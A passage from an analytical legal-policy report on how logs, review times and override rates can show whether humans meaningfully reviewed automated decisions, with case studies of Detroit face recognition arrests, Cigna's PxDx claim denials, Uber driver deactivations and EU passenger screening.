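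A police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the arrest warrant. Officers arrested Woodruff on 16 February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The detective who had requested the warrant said she realised at once that Woodruff could not be the woman in the footage and told her superior, the magistrate and the prosecutor. The court dismissed the charges on 7 March.

Woodruff sued the detective and lost in August 2025. The judge called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons" but held that Woodruff had not shown a lack of probable cause or any knowing or reckless falsehood in the warrant request. The judge did not decide whether the role of face recognition undermined the warrant, because the ACLU had made that argument and Woodruff declined to adopt it. Her lawyer said she would appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit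 Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

In a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, Chief White attributed the city's wrongful arrests to "human error" and said that officers had relied too heavily on the leads. He has a fair point, because police policy had always treated a match as a lead that needed further investigation. The two cases also cannot show how often second examiners fail, because when an examiner rejects a false match, there is no arrest or lawsuit and therefore no court papers.

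### What Detroit changed

The department first added more approvals. Under an August 2023 revision of the directive, an officer with a face recognition lead needed written permission from two commanding officers before making an arrest or requesting a warrant.

Williams's lawsuit produced the larger changes. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The agreement is attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The city did not admit liability, but the court can enforce the terms until June 2028. The police also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads, using a log of requests that began in February 2017.

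Under the most important new rule, police may no longer arrest someone or request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up. They also need independent and reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone location data. Phone location data does not depend on how similar two faces look, so it can reveal a false match that every examiner accepted. In Woodruff's case, the rule would have blocked the warrant request unless the detective had found such evidence.

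The settlement also requires that the officer who presents a photo line-up not know which photograph shows the suspect, and that the witness see the photographs one at a time. It has no equivalent rule for the examiners. The second examiner must corroborate the first one's lead, but the directive does not require anyone to hide the first examiner's answer from the second.

The new form for reporting a lead has spaces for the examiner, the peer reviewer and the supervisor. The unit may issue a lead only after all three have signed off, so a name on a properly completed form means that person approved the lead, not just that they were involved. In that respect the form is better evidence than the football club's two names. But the three reviewers share a single "finalized" time, so a reader could not tell how long the peer reviewer spent on the images. The form also has no space for their reasons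 or for an initial disagreement. By contrast, the commanding officers who approve the arrest each have boxes for "approved" and "denied", a signature and a date.

The form does record how many candidates the search produced, and the lead or vetting report must identify any features of the image that make the result less reliable. A defence lawyer could use both to challenge a match. However, the revised procedure drops the 2019 requirement to explain how the examiner reached the conclusion, so Detroit now requires less evidence that anyone examined the faces than it did before Woodruff's arrest.

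The separate audit log records the user's name and unit, the date of access, the case number and the justification. Police must keep it for at least a year, twice the AI Act's minimum. It covers access to the system but not the comparison of faces.

Detroit police ran nine facial recognition searches in 2025, and one produced a lead, BridgeDetroit reported. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* links the low number to the stricter rules. The other eight searches may have produced no lead because the images were poor, because the database did not contain the suspect, or because a second examiner rejected the first one's candidate. Only the last reason would be evidence that the second check works, and the totals do not show which reason applied to each search.

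## Cigna's claim denials and the time spent on each

Detroit's nine face recognition searches in 2025 are too few to show how carefully the reviewers work, but doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, signed hundreds of thousands of decisions, and the time they spent on each became the main evidence against the company. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna calls the figure inaccurate, and patients are suing the company over the practice.

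The AI Act might not treat such a system as high-risk even in Europe, because its list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but does not mention claims handling. Still, inferring from the time spent on a claim whether a person reviewed it poses the same problem under any law.

### How doctors signed denials in batches

Many US states require a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect this doctor to examine patient records, check the coverage policy and use medical judgement. Processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in dispute. Cigna therefore used to pay many cheap claims without looking at them.

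PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", made it easy for Cigna to refuse claims. Cigna and its critics largely agree on the first four steps below. The fifth is ProPublica's account, which Cigna disputes.

1. A doctor treats the patient and sends Cigna a bill with codes for the procedure and the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of conditions that justify the procedure.
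3. If it is, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If it is not, the software sends the claim to a medical director.
5. The director signs a batch of denials electronically without opening any patient's file.

A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Alan Muney, the former chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

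One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician, whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. His case shows that a denial could be wrong. It does not show that the first denial was made without review, since the second doctor cited his records and also refused. Appeals would not reveal most mistakes either. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

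### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor working full time could sign two months of denials in two and a half weeks. At five minutes each, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors for two months.

ProPublica does not explain how Cigna measured the time, but the number of denials per doctor provides a separate check on that figure. Each month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard with the number of PxDx cases each had handled, and former Cigna doctors said that these were all denials. The table shows the three directors whose totals ProPublica published for early 2022. It assumes that each director worked 40 eight-hour days and spent them only on PxDx cases.

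| Medical director | Denials in two months | Most time available for each | Total time at 1.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 121,000 | 9.5 seconds | 40 hours |
| Second | over 80,000 | 14.4 seconds | 27 hours |
| Third | over 63,000 | 18.3 seconds | 21 hours |

The third column does not depend on the disputed average. Even if the first director had worked day and night throughout January and February, she would have had only 42 seconds per claim. To dispute this figure, Cigna would have to show that the scorecard counted something other than separate denials, or that other people did some of the work. It did not respond to the reporters' detailed questions about the numbers.

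### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It later published a longer defence on its website, in which Cigna makes these points:

- PxDx speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and 94% of the claims it checks are paid automatically. Its denials are less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.
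- The check takes place after treatment, so no patient is refused care. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill patients for the refused amount.
- The treating doctor can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal.
- The software matches codes. It involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.
- Other insurers use similar processes, and PxDx is largely based on those of Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health programmes.
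- The savings go to the employers and other clients who pay for the plans, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.
- Medical directors review the claims where the codes do not match, and will discuss them with the treating doctor.

In a press release of July 2023, Cigna (2023) blamed "media misrepresentations" for confusion about the process.

Most of these points address a different criticism. The 94% are approvals, which need no medical director, while the dispute is about the other 6%. The comparison with the public programmes is also contested. According to ProPublica, the programmes' automatic system stops payment of wrongly coded claims but does not deny payment on medical grounds.

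The last point in the list does respond to the charge of nominal review, and Cigna expanded on it in court. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said that a medical director could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It said directors could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical research. Cigna also called the 1.2-second average inaccurate and said it would not support the patients' claims even if it were correct, but gave no figure of its own.

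This argument has some merit. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may need to compare only two codes. But in its motion to dismiss the lawsuit, Cigna (2024) relied on Muney's explanation in the ProPublica article that PxDx cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. Muney also said in that article that no doctor reviewed those claims, which makes him a difficult source for Cigna to rely on.

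### The lawsuits and the regulators

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. By June 2024, six plaintiffs wanted to represent everyone whose claims Cigna had denied through PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss in March 2025 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). When ruling on such a motion, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

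The judge did examine evidence on one factual question, whether PxDx had processed the claims of Kisting-Leung and two others. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three. The three plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence, so the judge found that PxDx had not processed their claims and dismissed their objections to it. He thus treated a missing record as proof that something had not happened. The same reasoning could hurt a company if its software normally records every file a reviewer opens but shows none for a disputed decision.

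All six plaintiffs lost their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three could continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duties as a plan administrator, and two of those could also sue under California's unfair competition law. According to the complaint, Cigna promised in its plans that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because the plaintiffs themselves said doctors were using the system. The judge held that Cigna does not keep the promise, as the plan words it, if an algorithm decides and a doctor merely "pushes the button."

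That ruling concerns what the promise means. The claim that Cigna's directors only pushed the button is still an allegation. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about the 1.2 seconds and denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted that it used PxDx on some claims of two of the remaining plaintiffs.

By August 2026 only two plaintiffs were left, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar proposed class action in Connecticut shares the testimony of Cigna's witnesses. Cigna tried to have that case dismissed in March 2024, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The 1.2-second average,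 which Cigna denies, has not yet been tested at trial.

Maryland's insurance authority told ProPublica that the system as described raised "some red flags", and that directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports that state insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers raised concerns after ProPublica published its story. These were reactions to a journalist's description, not findings that Cigna had broken the law.

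### What review times can disprove

The loan officer clicked after six seconds, which was strong evidence that she had not examined the file. A long time with the page open is much weaker evidence that someone examined a file, because they may have left it open without reading it.

Suppose that 50 of 100 reviews are careful, and all of these last more than two minutes. The other 50 are nominal, but 10 of them also last more than two minutes because the doctor left the page open. Any shorter review must then be nominal. Of the 60 longer reviews, 50 are careful, so a long time raises the probability of a careful review from 50% to 83%. The insurer could easily make this evidence useless by having its software block the "deny" button for two minutes. All 100 reviews would then be long, and the probability would fall back to 50%.

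Whether a review was too short depends on what the reviewer had to do. At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the directors could have read the patient files for very few claims, but Cigna argues that their task was smaller than that. Assuming the 100-hour total is correct, the next table shows how many of the 300,000 claims could have received a review of a given length if the directors had spent no time on the rest.

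| Shortest adequate review | Most claims that could have received it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds, to compare two codes | 120,000 | 40% |
| 10 seconds | 36,000 | 12% |
| 1 minute | 6,000 | 2% |
| 5 minutes, to read a short file | 1,200 | 0.4% |

Even if three seconds is enough, at least 60% of the claims did not get an adequate individual review. Cigna's best remaining argument is that the doctors did not need to treat each claim separately. If a batch contained 50 claims for the same vitamin D test, a director could recall the policy once and scan a list of 50 diagnosis codes in a minute, or 1.2 seconds per claim. ProPublica does not report how Cigna grouped its batches. The documents and testimony in the lawsuits could settle this question, which matters more than whether the true average was one second or two.

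A low average time per claim is informative even though it does not show how the time was distributed. If the director spent one minute on 50 claims, she may have glanced at all of them or studied one and ignored the other 49, but she cannot have studied many.

High averages are much less reliable. If a doctor approves 99 denials in one second each and leaves the hundredth open during a two-hour meeting, the average is 73 seconds, but the median, the time of the middle case, is still one second. An investigator should ask for the individual times and compare easy cases with hard ones, because ten seconds may be ample for a bill with an obviously wrong code and far too little for a disputed operation.

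The time a doctor spends on a claim also depends on her employer. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracks every minute its staff doctors spend deciding whether to pay for care. Debby Day, a medical director there for nearly 15 years, said her bosses told her in 2020 to work faster or risk dismissal. She had been catching errors in files that nurses had already reviewed. One file listed a newborn's mother as the patient, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Her managers treated her slower pace as a performance problem, although it was a sign of careful work. If her account is right, the timing data also bear on whether Cigna's doctors were free to disagree with the software or with a nurse, because a speed target gives them less opportunity to do so.

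### Whether an Article 12 log would allow the same calculation

The Cigna figures came from the company's records of staff productivity, which someone showed to journalists. Article 12(2) of the AI Act does not require such records. To repeat the calculation for a European system, an authority would need the time of each approval, the account that gave it and the outputs it covered. As the recruitment example showed, a provider has only an arguable duty to log approvals and might leave out the account.

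To time a single decision, the authority would also need to know when the output appeared on the reviewer's screen, and Article 12(2) probably does not require the system to record that time. The time when the software produced the output is a poor substitute, because a claim may wait in a queue for days before anyone opens it.

Over many decisions, approval times can show, without display times, that a reviewer was not reading files as she went. If one account approves 3,000 denials in an hour, the average gap is 1.2 seconds. Without account names, the same 3,000 approvals could be the work of one doctor clicking through batches or of a hundred doctors spending two minutes on each claim. The two cases would look the same in a log that identifies only the customer organisation, like that of the start-up that prepared for Article 12.

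A patient who obtained the log entry for her own claim might see that a doctor signed the denial at 11:42, but she would need the neighbouring entries to discover that the doctor had signed 49 others in the same minute. Those entries concern other patients, so her right to her own personal data would probably not cover them.

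## Uber's dismissed drivers and the proof of human involvement

Cigna has not yet had to prove at trial that its doctors reviewed claims, but Uber has had to defend its human review in court in Amsterdam. Drivers whose accounts it had closed for alleged fraud argued that software had dismissed them, and Uber replied that two employees had looked into each case. A district court accepted this in March 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal mostly rejected it in April 2023.

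### Article 22 and token involvement

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

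Because of the word "solely", a company can avoid the article by having a person take part in the decision, which gives it a reason to add someone who merely clicks to approve. The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In his lecture slides, the law professor Zwenne (2022) quotes the guidelines' example of a decision that is not solely automated, in which a person reviews what is in effect a recommendation from software and takes other factors into account.

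Under the guidelines, organisations should also record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in their data protection impact assessments. Like the assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act, a data protection impact assessment describes a procedure and does not record each review.

The Dutch data protection authority's later draft guidance, from March 2025, is more detailed. It requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. A company whose reviewers have never overruled the software would therefore need to explain why.

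Article 22 has not changed in 2026. The July amendment that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules did not amend it, but a separate proposal, also called the Digital Omnibus, would rewrite it. According to PPC Land, the European Commission's version, published in November 2025, would replace the individual right with conditions for when automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company may use a fully automated decision even where a human could have made it. Fewer companies would then need to claim that a person was involved.

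That version may not be adopted. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

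### Two employees and a unanimous decision

Four drivers brought the case about fraud. Uber had told each of them that it had closed their account permanently. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* sets out how Uber said it reached such decisions:

1. Software called ERAF looks for signs of fraud, using dozens of rules.
2. Two members of Uber's operational risk team examine the case.
3. Internal protocols require them to analyse other facts and circumstances besides the software's information, in order to confirm fraud or rule it out.

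The two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling. On paper this resembles the AI Act's two-person rule for face recognition.

The district court accepted that people had made these decisions. But in a parallel case that month against Ola, another ride-hailing company, it found that one decision was fully automated and ordered Ola to explain the logic behind it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

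### What the appeal court found missing

The Court of Appeal reversed the finding for three of the four drivers. As the barrister Turner (2023) reports, it held that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, although Uber had described two human reviewers and a procedure for them to follow.

According to BDK Advokati, Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome. The protocol required them to look beyond the software's information, but this requirement is not evidence that they did so for a particular driver. To meet the guidelines, Uber would have had to show which facts the employees considered and why these confirmed the fraud. It would also have needed evidence of the employees' training and experience to show that they were competent to judge the matter.

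The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples or figures showing that the risk team in Kraków had contacted other drivers after a first warning and a temporary block, and then decided their cases on the basis of a conversation. Statistics about other drivers might therefore have helped Uber, though they could not have proved what happened to these three.

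The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute this. The court found that the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

An interview is good evidence because the driver was there and can confirm or deny that someone from Uber spoke to him. He cannot know whether an employee in Kraków opened his trip records. But an interview does not reliably show whether the review was careful. An employee might listen politely and then follow the software's suggestion, and two analysts might study a driver's trips carefully for an hour without calling him. Interviews are also impractical for some decisions. The employer in the recruitment example could hardly interview all 380 people it rejected.

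### Who has to prove it

Dutch civil procedure normally requires the party that relies on a fact to prove it. The drivers argued that there had been no meaningful human involvement, which is difficult for an outsider to prove. They still won, because Uber had explained too little. Zwenne asked on Zwenneblog (2023) whether the court had partly reversed the burden of proof.

The result can also be explained without reversing the burden of proof. Dutch courts expect a party that disputes a claim to give reasons, and they expect more detail from a party that has all the relevant information. If that party only denies the claim in general terms, the court can treat the claim as established. On this view, the drivers kept the burden of proof, but Uber had to describe its review in enough detail for them to challenge it. The GDPR's general duty to demonstrate compliance also supports requiring that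 detail from Uber.

Which side bears the burden of proof matters when the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose Uber had produced a log showing that both employees had kept a driver's trip records open for four minutes. If the driver bore the burden, the log might have defeated his claim, because he could not show that the employees had read nothing. A judge could still ask what they had concluded from the records if the burden were on Uber.

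In the lawsuit against Cigna, by contrast, the missing denial letters counted against three patients. Uber's lack of detail counted against Uber.

Uber also had a commercial reason to say little, because a full account of what its reviewers examined would have revealed some of the signals it looks for. It argued that information about its anti-fraud processes was a trade secret, which fraudsters and competitors could exploit. The court held that trade secrets did not justify refusing the drivers all information about the automated decision. A company that wants to keep its fraud checks secret and also prove that humans carried them out will often have to choose between the two, or ask the court to restrict who sees the evidence.

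### What a log could have added

The table compares what Uber told the courts with what a detailed automatic log might have contained.

| Question | Uber's account | What a log could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Who the overseer was | Two members of the risk team | The two employees' accounts, but not their training |
| Whether they acted on this output | Both had to agree to close the account | Two timed confirmations linked to the driver |
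| Whether they examined it | Protocols required them to analyse other facts | Which trips, payments and messages each of them opened |
| Whether they could have decided otherwise | They could rule out fraud | How often either of them had cleared a driver the software had flagged |

Uber could easily have produced entries for the first two questions, but they would not have won the case. They would have proved that two people confirmed each closure, but the court wanted to know whether the confirmations were more than symbolic. The AI Act's minimum log for face recognition would have helped Uber's case even less, because it need not include the verifiers' answers.

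A log of which records each employee opened would have been more useful. If the software had flagged a driver for suspicious trips, and the log showed that both employees had opened the route data and the passengers' complaints before confirming, Uber could at least have argued that they considered facts beyond the software's signal. The employees' written reasons would have been better still, but an automatic log contains reasons only if someone types them in.

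Figures on how many flagged drivers the team cleared could have helped answer the fourth question. If the team had cleared 90 of the last 400 drivers the software flagged, it would be hard to call its reviews as a whole symbolic. If it had cleared none, Uber would have needed to show that the software was almost always right. But the figures could mislead, because the team might have cleared 90 obvious errors, such as duplicate accounts, and confirmed the other flags without reading the cases.

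These entries would have shown whether Uber let the drivers give their side only if employees had phoned or written to them through the same software. A note of a call in a separate case-management system would have been better evidence on this point, which decided the fourth driver's case.

The AI Act might not have required Uber to keep a log at all. It lists systems used in decisions to end a work relationship as high-risk, but its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and ERAF may be such software. Article 22 of the GDPR applies whether or not the software counts as AI under the Act.

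### Penalties and a fine

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell drivers which factors had led to the decisions and how much weight each had carried. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from ADCU, a union with an interest in the case, reports that the district court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied for two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. The court put the penalties Uber owed at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber had provided more information about the human review and argued again that the decisions were not automated. The judge rejected that argument because the Court of Appeal had already decided the point, which suggests that evidence of human involvement may come too late if a company gathers it after losing.

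In a larger case about automated decisions, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026 over events between 2018 and 2022, following complaints from 171 French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". The finding covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, but not the permanent closures for fraud in the earlier case. Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision yet, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

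The authority says that computers sometimes decided to permanently deactivate drivers with low ratings. Uber disputes this part of the finding. In a Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*, the company said that it had never automated such decisions.

An automatic log is well suited to settling this disagreement. If an entry from an employee's account precedes each permanent deactivation, the authority is probably wrong. If the software closed accounts as soon as a rating fell below a threshold, with no employee entry in between, Uber is wrong. The log would be much less useful if it contained those entries but the authority argued that the employees had approved everything without looking, which is where the 2023 dispute began.

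Uber also faces a collective claim in the Netherlands over how it sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimant argues that Uber's system does both without human intervention, in breach of Article 22.

### When the score is already the decision

The Amsterdam case concerned the people at the end of the process. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered an earlier stage in Case C-634/21. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information, while its customers made the decisions.

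The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22, if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a calculation that only SCHUFA knew.

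Suppose a bank's log shows that a loan officer clicked "confirm" six seconds after the score. Under the SCHUFA ruling, that click does not settle whether a human made the decision. The score may already have been the decision, depending on how much the officer relied on it.

A single pair of entries cannot show that, but many pairs can help. Suppose officers refused 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. This would suggest that the bank drew strongly on the score, but the officers might have refused most of these people anyway because their debts were too high. To find out, the bank could hide the score from officers in a random sample of such cases.

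| Refusals per 100 low-scored applicants when officers see the score | Refusals per 100 when the score is hidden | Extra refusals when officers see the score |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 98 | 1 |
| 99 | 70 | 29 |

In the first row, the officers reach almost the same result without the score, so the score probably has little influence on them. In the second row, showing the score adds 29 refusals per 100 applicants. An ordinary log records only the first column, which is identical in both rows. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

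The ruling concerned a score that one company supplied to another. A bank that runs its own scoring software produces both the score and the refusal, so a court could ask directly whether the loan officer's part was meaningful. How closely refusals follow scores would be relevant evidence in that case too. Under either approach, the decision is not solely automated if the officer weighs the applicant's recent pay rise against the score and can approve the loan, however quickly the software produced its recommendation.

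The rejection in the recruitment example is harder to defend, because applicant 173 scored below the cut-off and never appeared on the recruiter's screen. The employer could argue that a person had considered applicant 173 if the recruiter had read all the applications beforehand. If the recruiter had read none of them, the score determined the rejection and the recruiter's approval only allowed it to go out. The log is the same in both cases, so the employer would need the recruiter's own notes or testimony to show that the recruiter had read the applications.

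## Airline passenger screening and the duty to document review

The recruiter's own notes would be the best evidence of how she reached her decision, but the AI Act does not require her to write any. EU law on airline passenger screening is stricter. A person must review every match the software finds, and in June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the authorities must also document that review.

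### From booking to police check

A passenger name record (PNR) is the information an airline holds about a booking, such as the itinerary, payment method, baggage and seat. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (2016), known as the PNR Directive, allows member states to use these records only against terrorism and serious crime. Each state except Denmark must have a passenger information unit, which screens travellers in five steps:

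1. The airline sends the unit its booking data 24 to 48 hours before departure, and again once boarding has closed.
2. Software compares the data with police databases or with criteria the unit has set in advance (Article 6(3)).
3. An officer reviews each match individually "by non-automated means" to check whether another authority needs to act (Article 6(5)).
4. The unit passes on the matches that survive this review, case by case, to the police, customs or another competent authority (Article 6(6)).
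5. That authority decides what to do. Under Article 7(6), it may not take a decision that significantly affects the passenger only because of the automated processing.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviews how the directive works, describes both types of match. A passenger may share a name with somebody on a watch list, or may have paid cash at the last minute for a ticket on a route that drug traffickers often use. An officer can often rule out a namesake by comparing dates of birth, but has to use judgement about the cash ticket, because innocent people buy such tickets too.

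Neither of the directive's two provisions on records mentions the individual review. Article 13(6) requires the unit to record every collection, consultation, disclosure and erasure of passenger data, and to keep these records for five years. For consultations and disclosures, the record must show the purpose, date and time and, as far as possible, who was responsible. Article 13(5) requires the unit to document its "processing systems and procedures", including which staff have access to the data.

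### What the Court of Justice added

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian association, decided in July 2017 to challenge Belgium's PNR law. The Belgian Constitutional Court then referred ten questions to the Court of Justice, according to *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation*.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but read many limits into it. The court noted that human review had shown that at least five out of six automatic matches in 2018 and 2019 were wrong. It said the suitability of the whole system therefore "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check.

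The judgment also bars the officer from passing on a match if the review yields no reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if she has reason to believe that the processing led to a discriminatory result. The suspected offence must have an objective link with air travel, even an indirect one. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) treats checking this link as part of the individual review.

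Paragraphs 205 to 207 of the judgment set three requirements for the review:

- Member states must adopt clear and precise rules that guide the officers and ensure a uniform practice within the unit.
- The unit must have objective review criteria, which officers use to decide whether a match deserves further examination.
- The unit must document all processing in the advance screening, "including in the context of the individual review", so that its lawfulness can be verified and the unit can monitor itself.

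The court derived the third requirement from Article 13(5) and a recital under which all processing should be "logged or documented". *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, objects that some of the court's new limits have no support in the text. The documentation duty has some support in the recital, but the court still extended Article 13(5), which is about systems and procedures, to cover the review of individual matches.

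The judgment does not list what the documentation must contain. A unit could argue that its consultation records and a written procedure are enough, since Article 13(5) concerns procedures. The better argument is that the documentation must make it possible to verify that a review was lawful. A review is lawful only if the officer had grounds for suspicion under the unit's criteria, and an entry that reads "reviewed, confirmed" does not show whether the officer did.

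An adequate entry could still be short. For the cash ticket, the officer might write, "Booked the day before, two large suitcases for a one-night stay, criteria 2 and 5 met, passed to customs." She could write this without much thought, or pick it from a menu, but it commits her to facts an inspector can compare with the booking and to criteria the inspector can read. Uber had a protocol setting out what its employees should analyse, but no account of what they found about a particular driver.

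The judgment also gives travellers more access than the AI Act gives a rejected job applicant. A traveller must be able to understand how the screening and review criteria work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. If she does, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, and she must be able to as well unless state security is at risk. In practice, she may never go to court, because a passenger whom customs officers search at the airport may not know that software selected her.

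### Self-learning systems

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the word "pre-determined" in the directive rules out self-learning systems that can change the screening criteria without human intervention or review. The ban may not cover a model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged. But the court also objected that the individual review may become redundant if an AI system is so opaque that nobody can tell why it produced a match, and this objection would apply to that model too.

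The same problem limits what a duty to document review could achieve for high-risk systems under the AI Act. An officer who knows that the software flagged a passenger for a late cash booking can write down why she found the booking suspicious or harmless. If she receives only a risk score of 0.83, she can record her own opinion of the passenger, but she cannot assess the basis for the score.

### What an override rate shows

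The European Commission reports that the software flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and the units passed on 0.11% of all passengers to other authorities. The figures for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. The table shows the override rates calculated from these figures.

| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 2,500 | 5,900 |
| Passed on after review | 400 | 1,100 |
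| Rejected on review | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Override rate | 84% | 81% |

The rate for 2019 is slightly lower than the court's "at least five out of six" (83%). It also differs slightly from the software's error rate, because some units reject correct matches when the offence falls outside the directive.

An override rate of 81% is good evidence that the officers, as a group, were not simply approving what the software proposed. If officers always confirm the matches they do not look at, at most 19% of matches went unexamined. But the confirmed matches are the ones that expose a passenger to a police check, and the override rate is little evidence of whether officers examined them.

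| | Careful unit | Partly careless unit |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Matches that deserve to be passed on | 190 | 100 |
| Matches that officers examine | 1,000 | 900 |
| Rejected after examination | 810 | 810 |
| Passed on after examination | 190 | 90 |
| Passed on without examination | 0 | 100 |
| Override rate | 81% | 81% |
| False matches among the 190 passed on | 0 | 90 |

In the second unit, officers skip the review of only one match in ten. Yet most of the passengers the unit passes on have had no real review, and nearly half of them are false matches. A passenger who sues this unit cannot learn from its override rate whether an officer examined her booking.

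The outcomes would distinguish the two units, because police would find nothing against many of the passengers referred by the second unit. However, the Commission found that passenger information units in some states receive little feedback from the police. The authorities cite confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations. One state reported that its authorities saw no legal basis for giving feedback on individual cases.

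A high override rate can also result from the opposite kind of carelessness, when a unit with too many matches and too few officers dismisses most of the matches unread. Few passengers would complain, and the override rate would look excellent, but the unit could miss the people the screening is meant to find.

Low override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose loan officers at a bank override 20 of 1,000 recommendations. The system may have made 20 mistakes, and the officers caught them all. Or it may have made 200, but the officers examined only 100 recommendations and caught the 20 mistakes among them. The override rate is 2% in both cases. To tell these cases apart, an authority needs a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong, for example from a test on cases with known answers.

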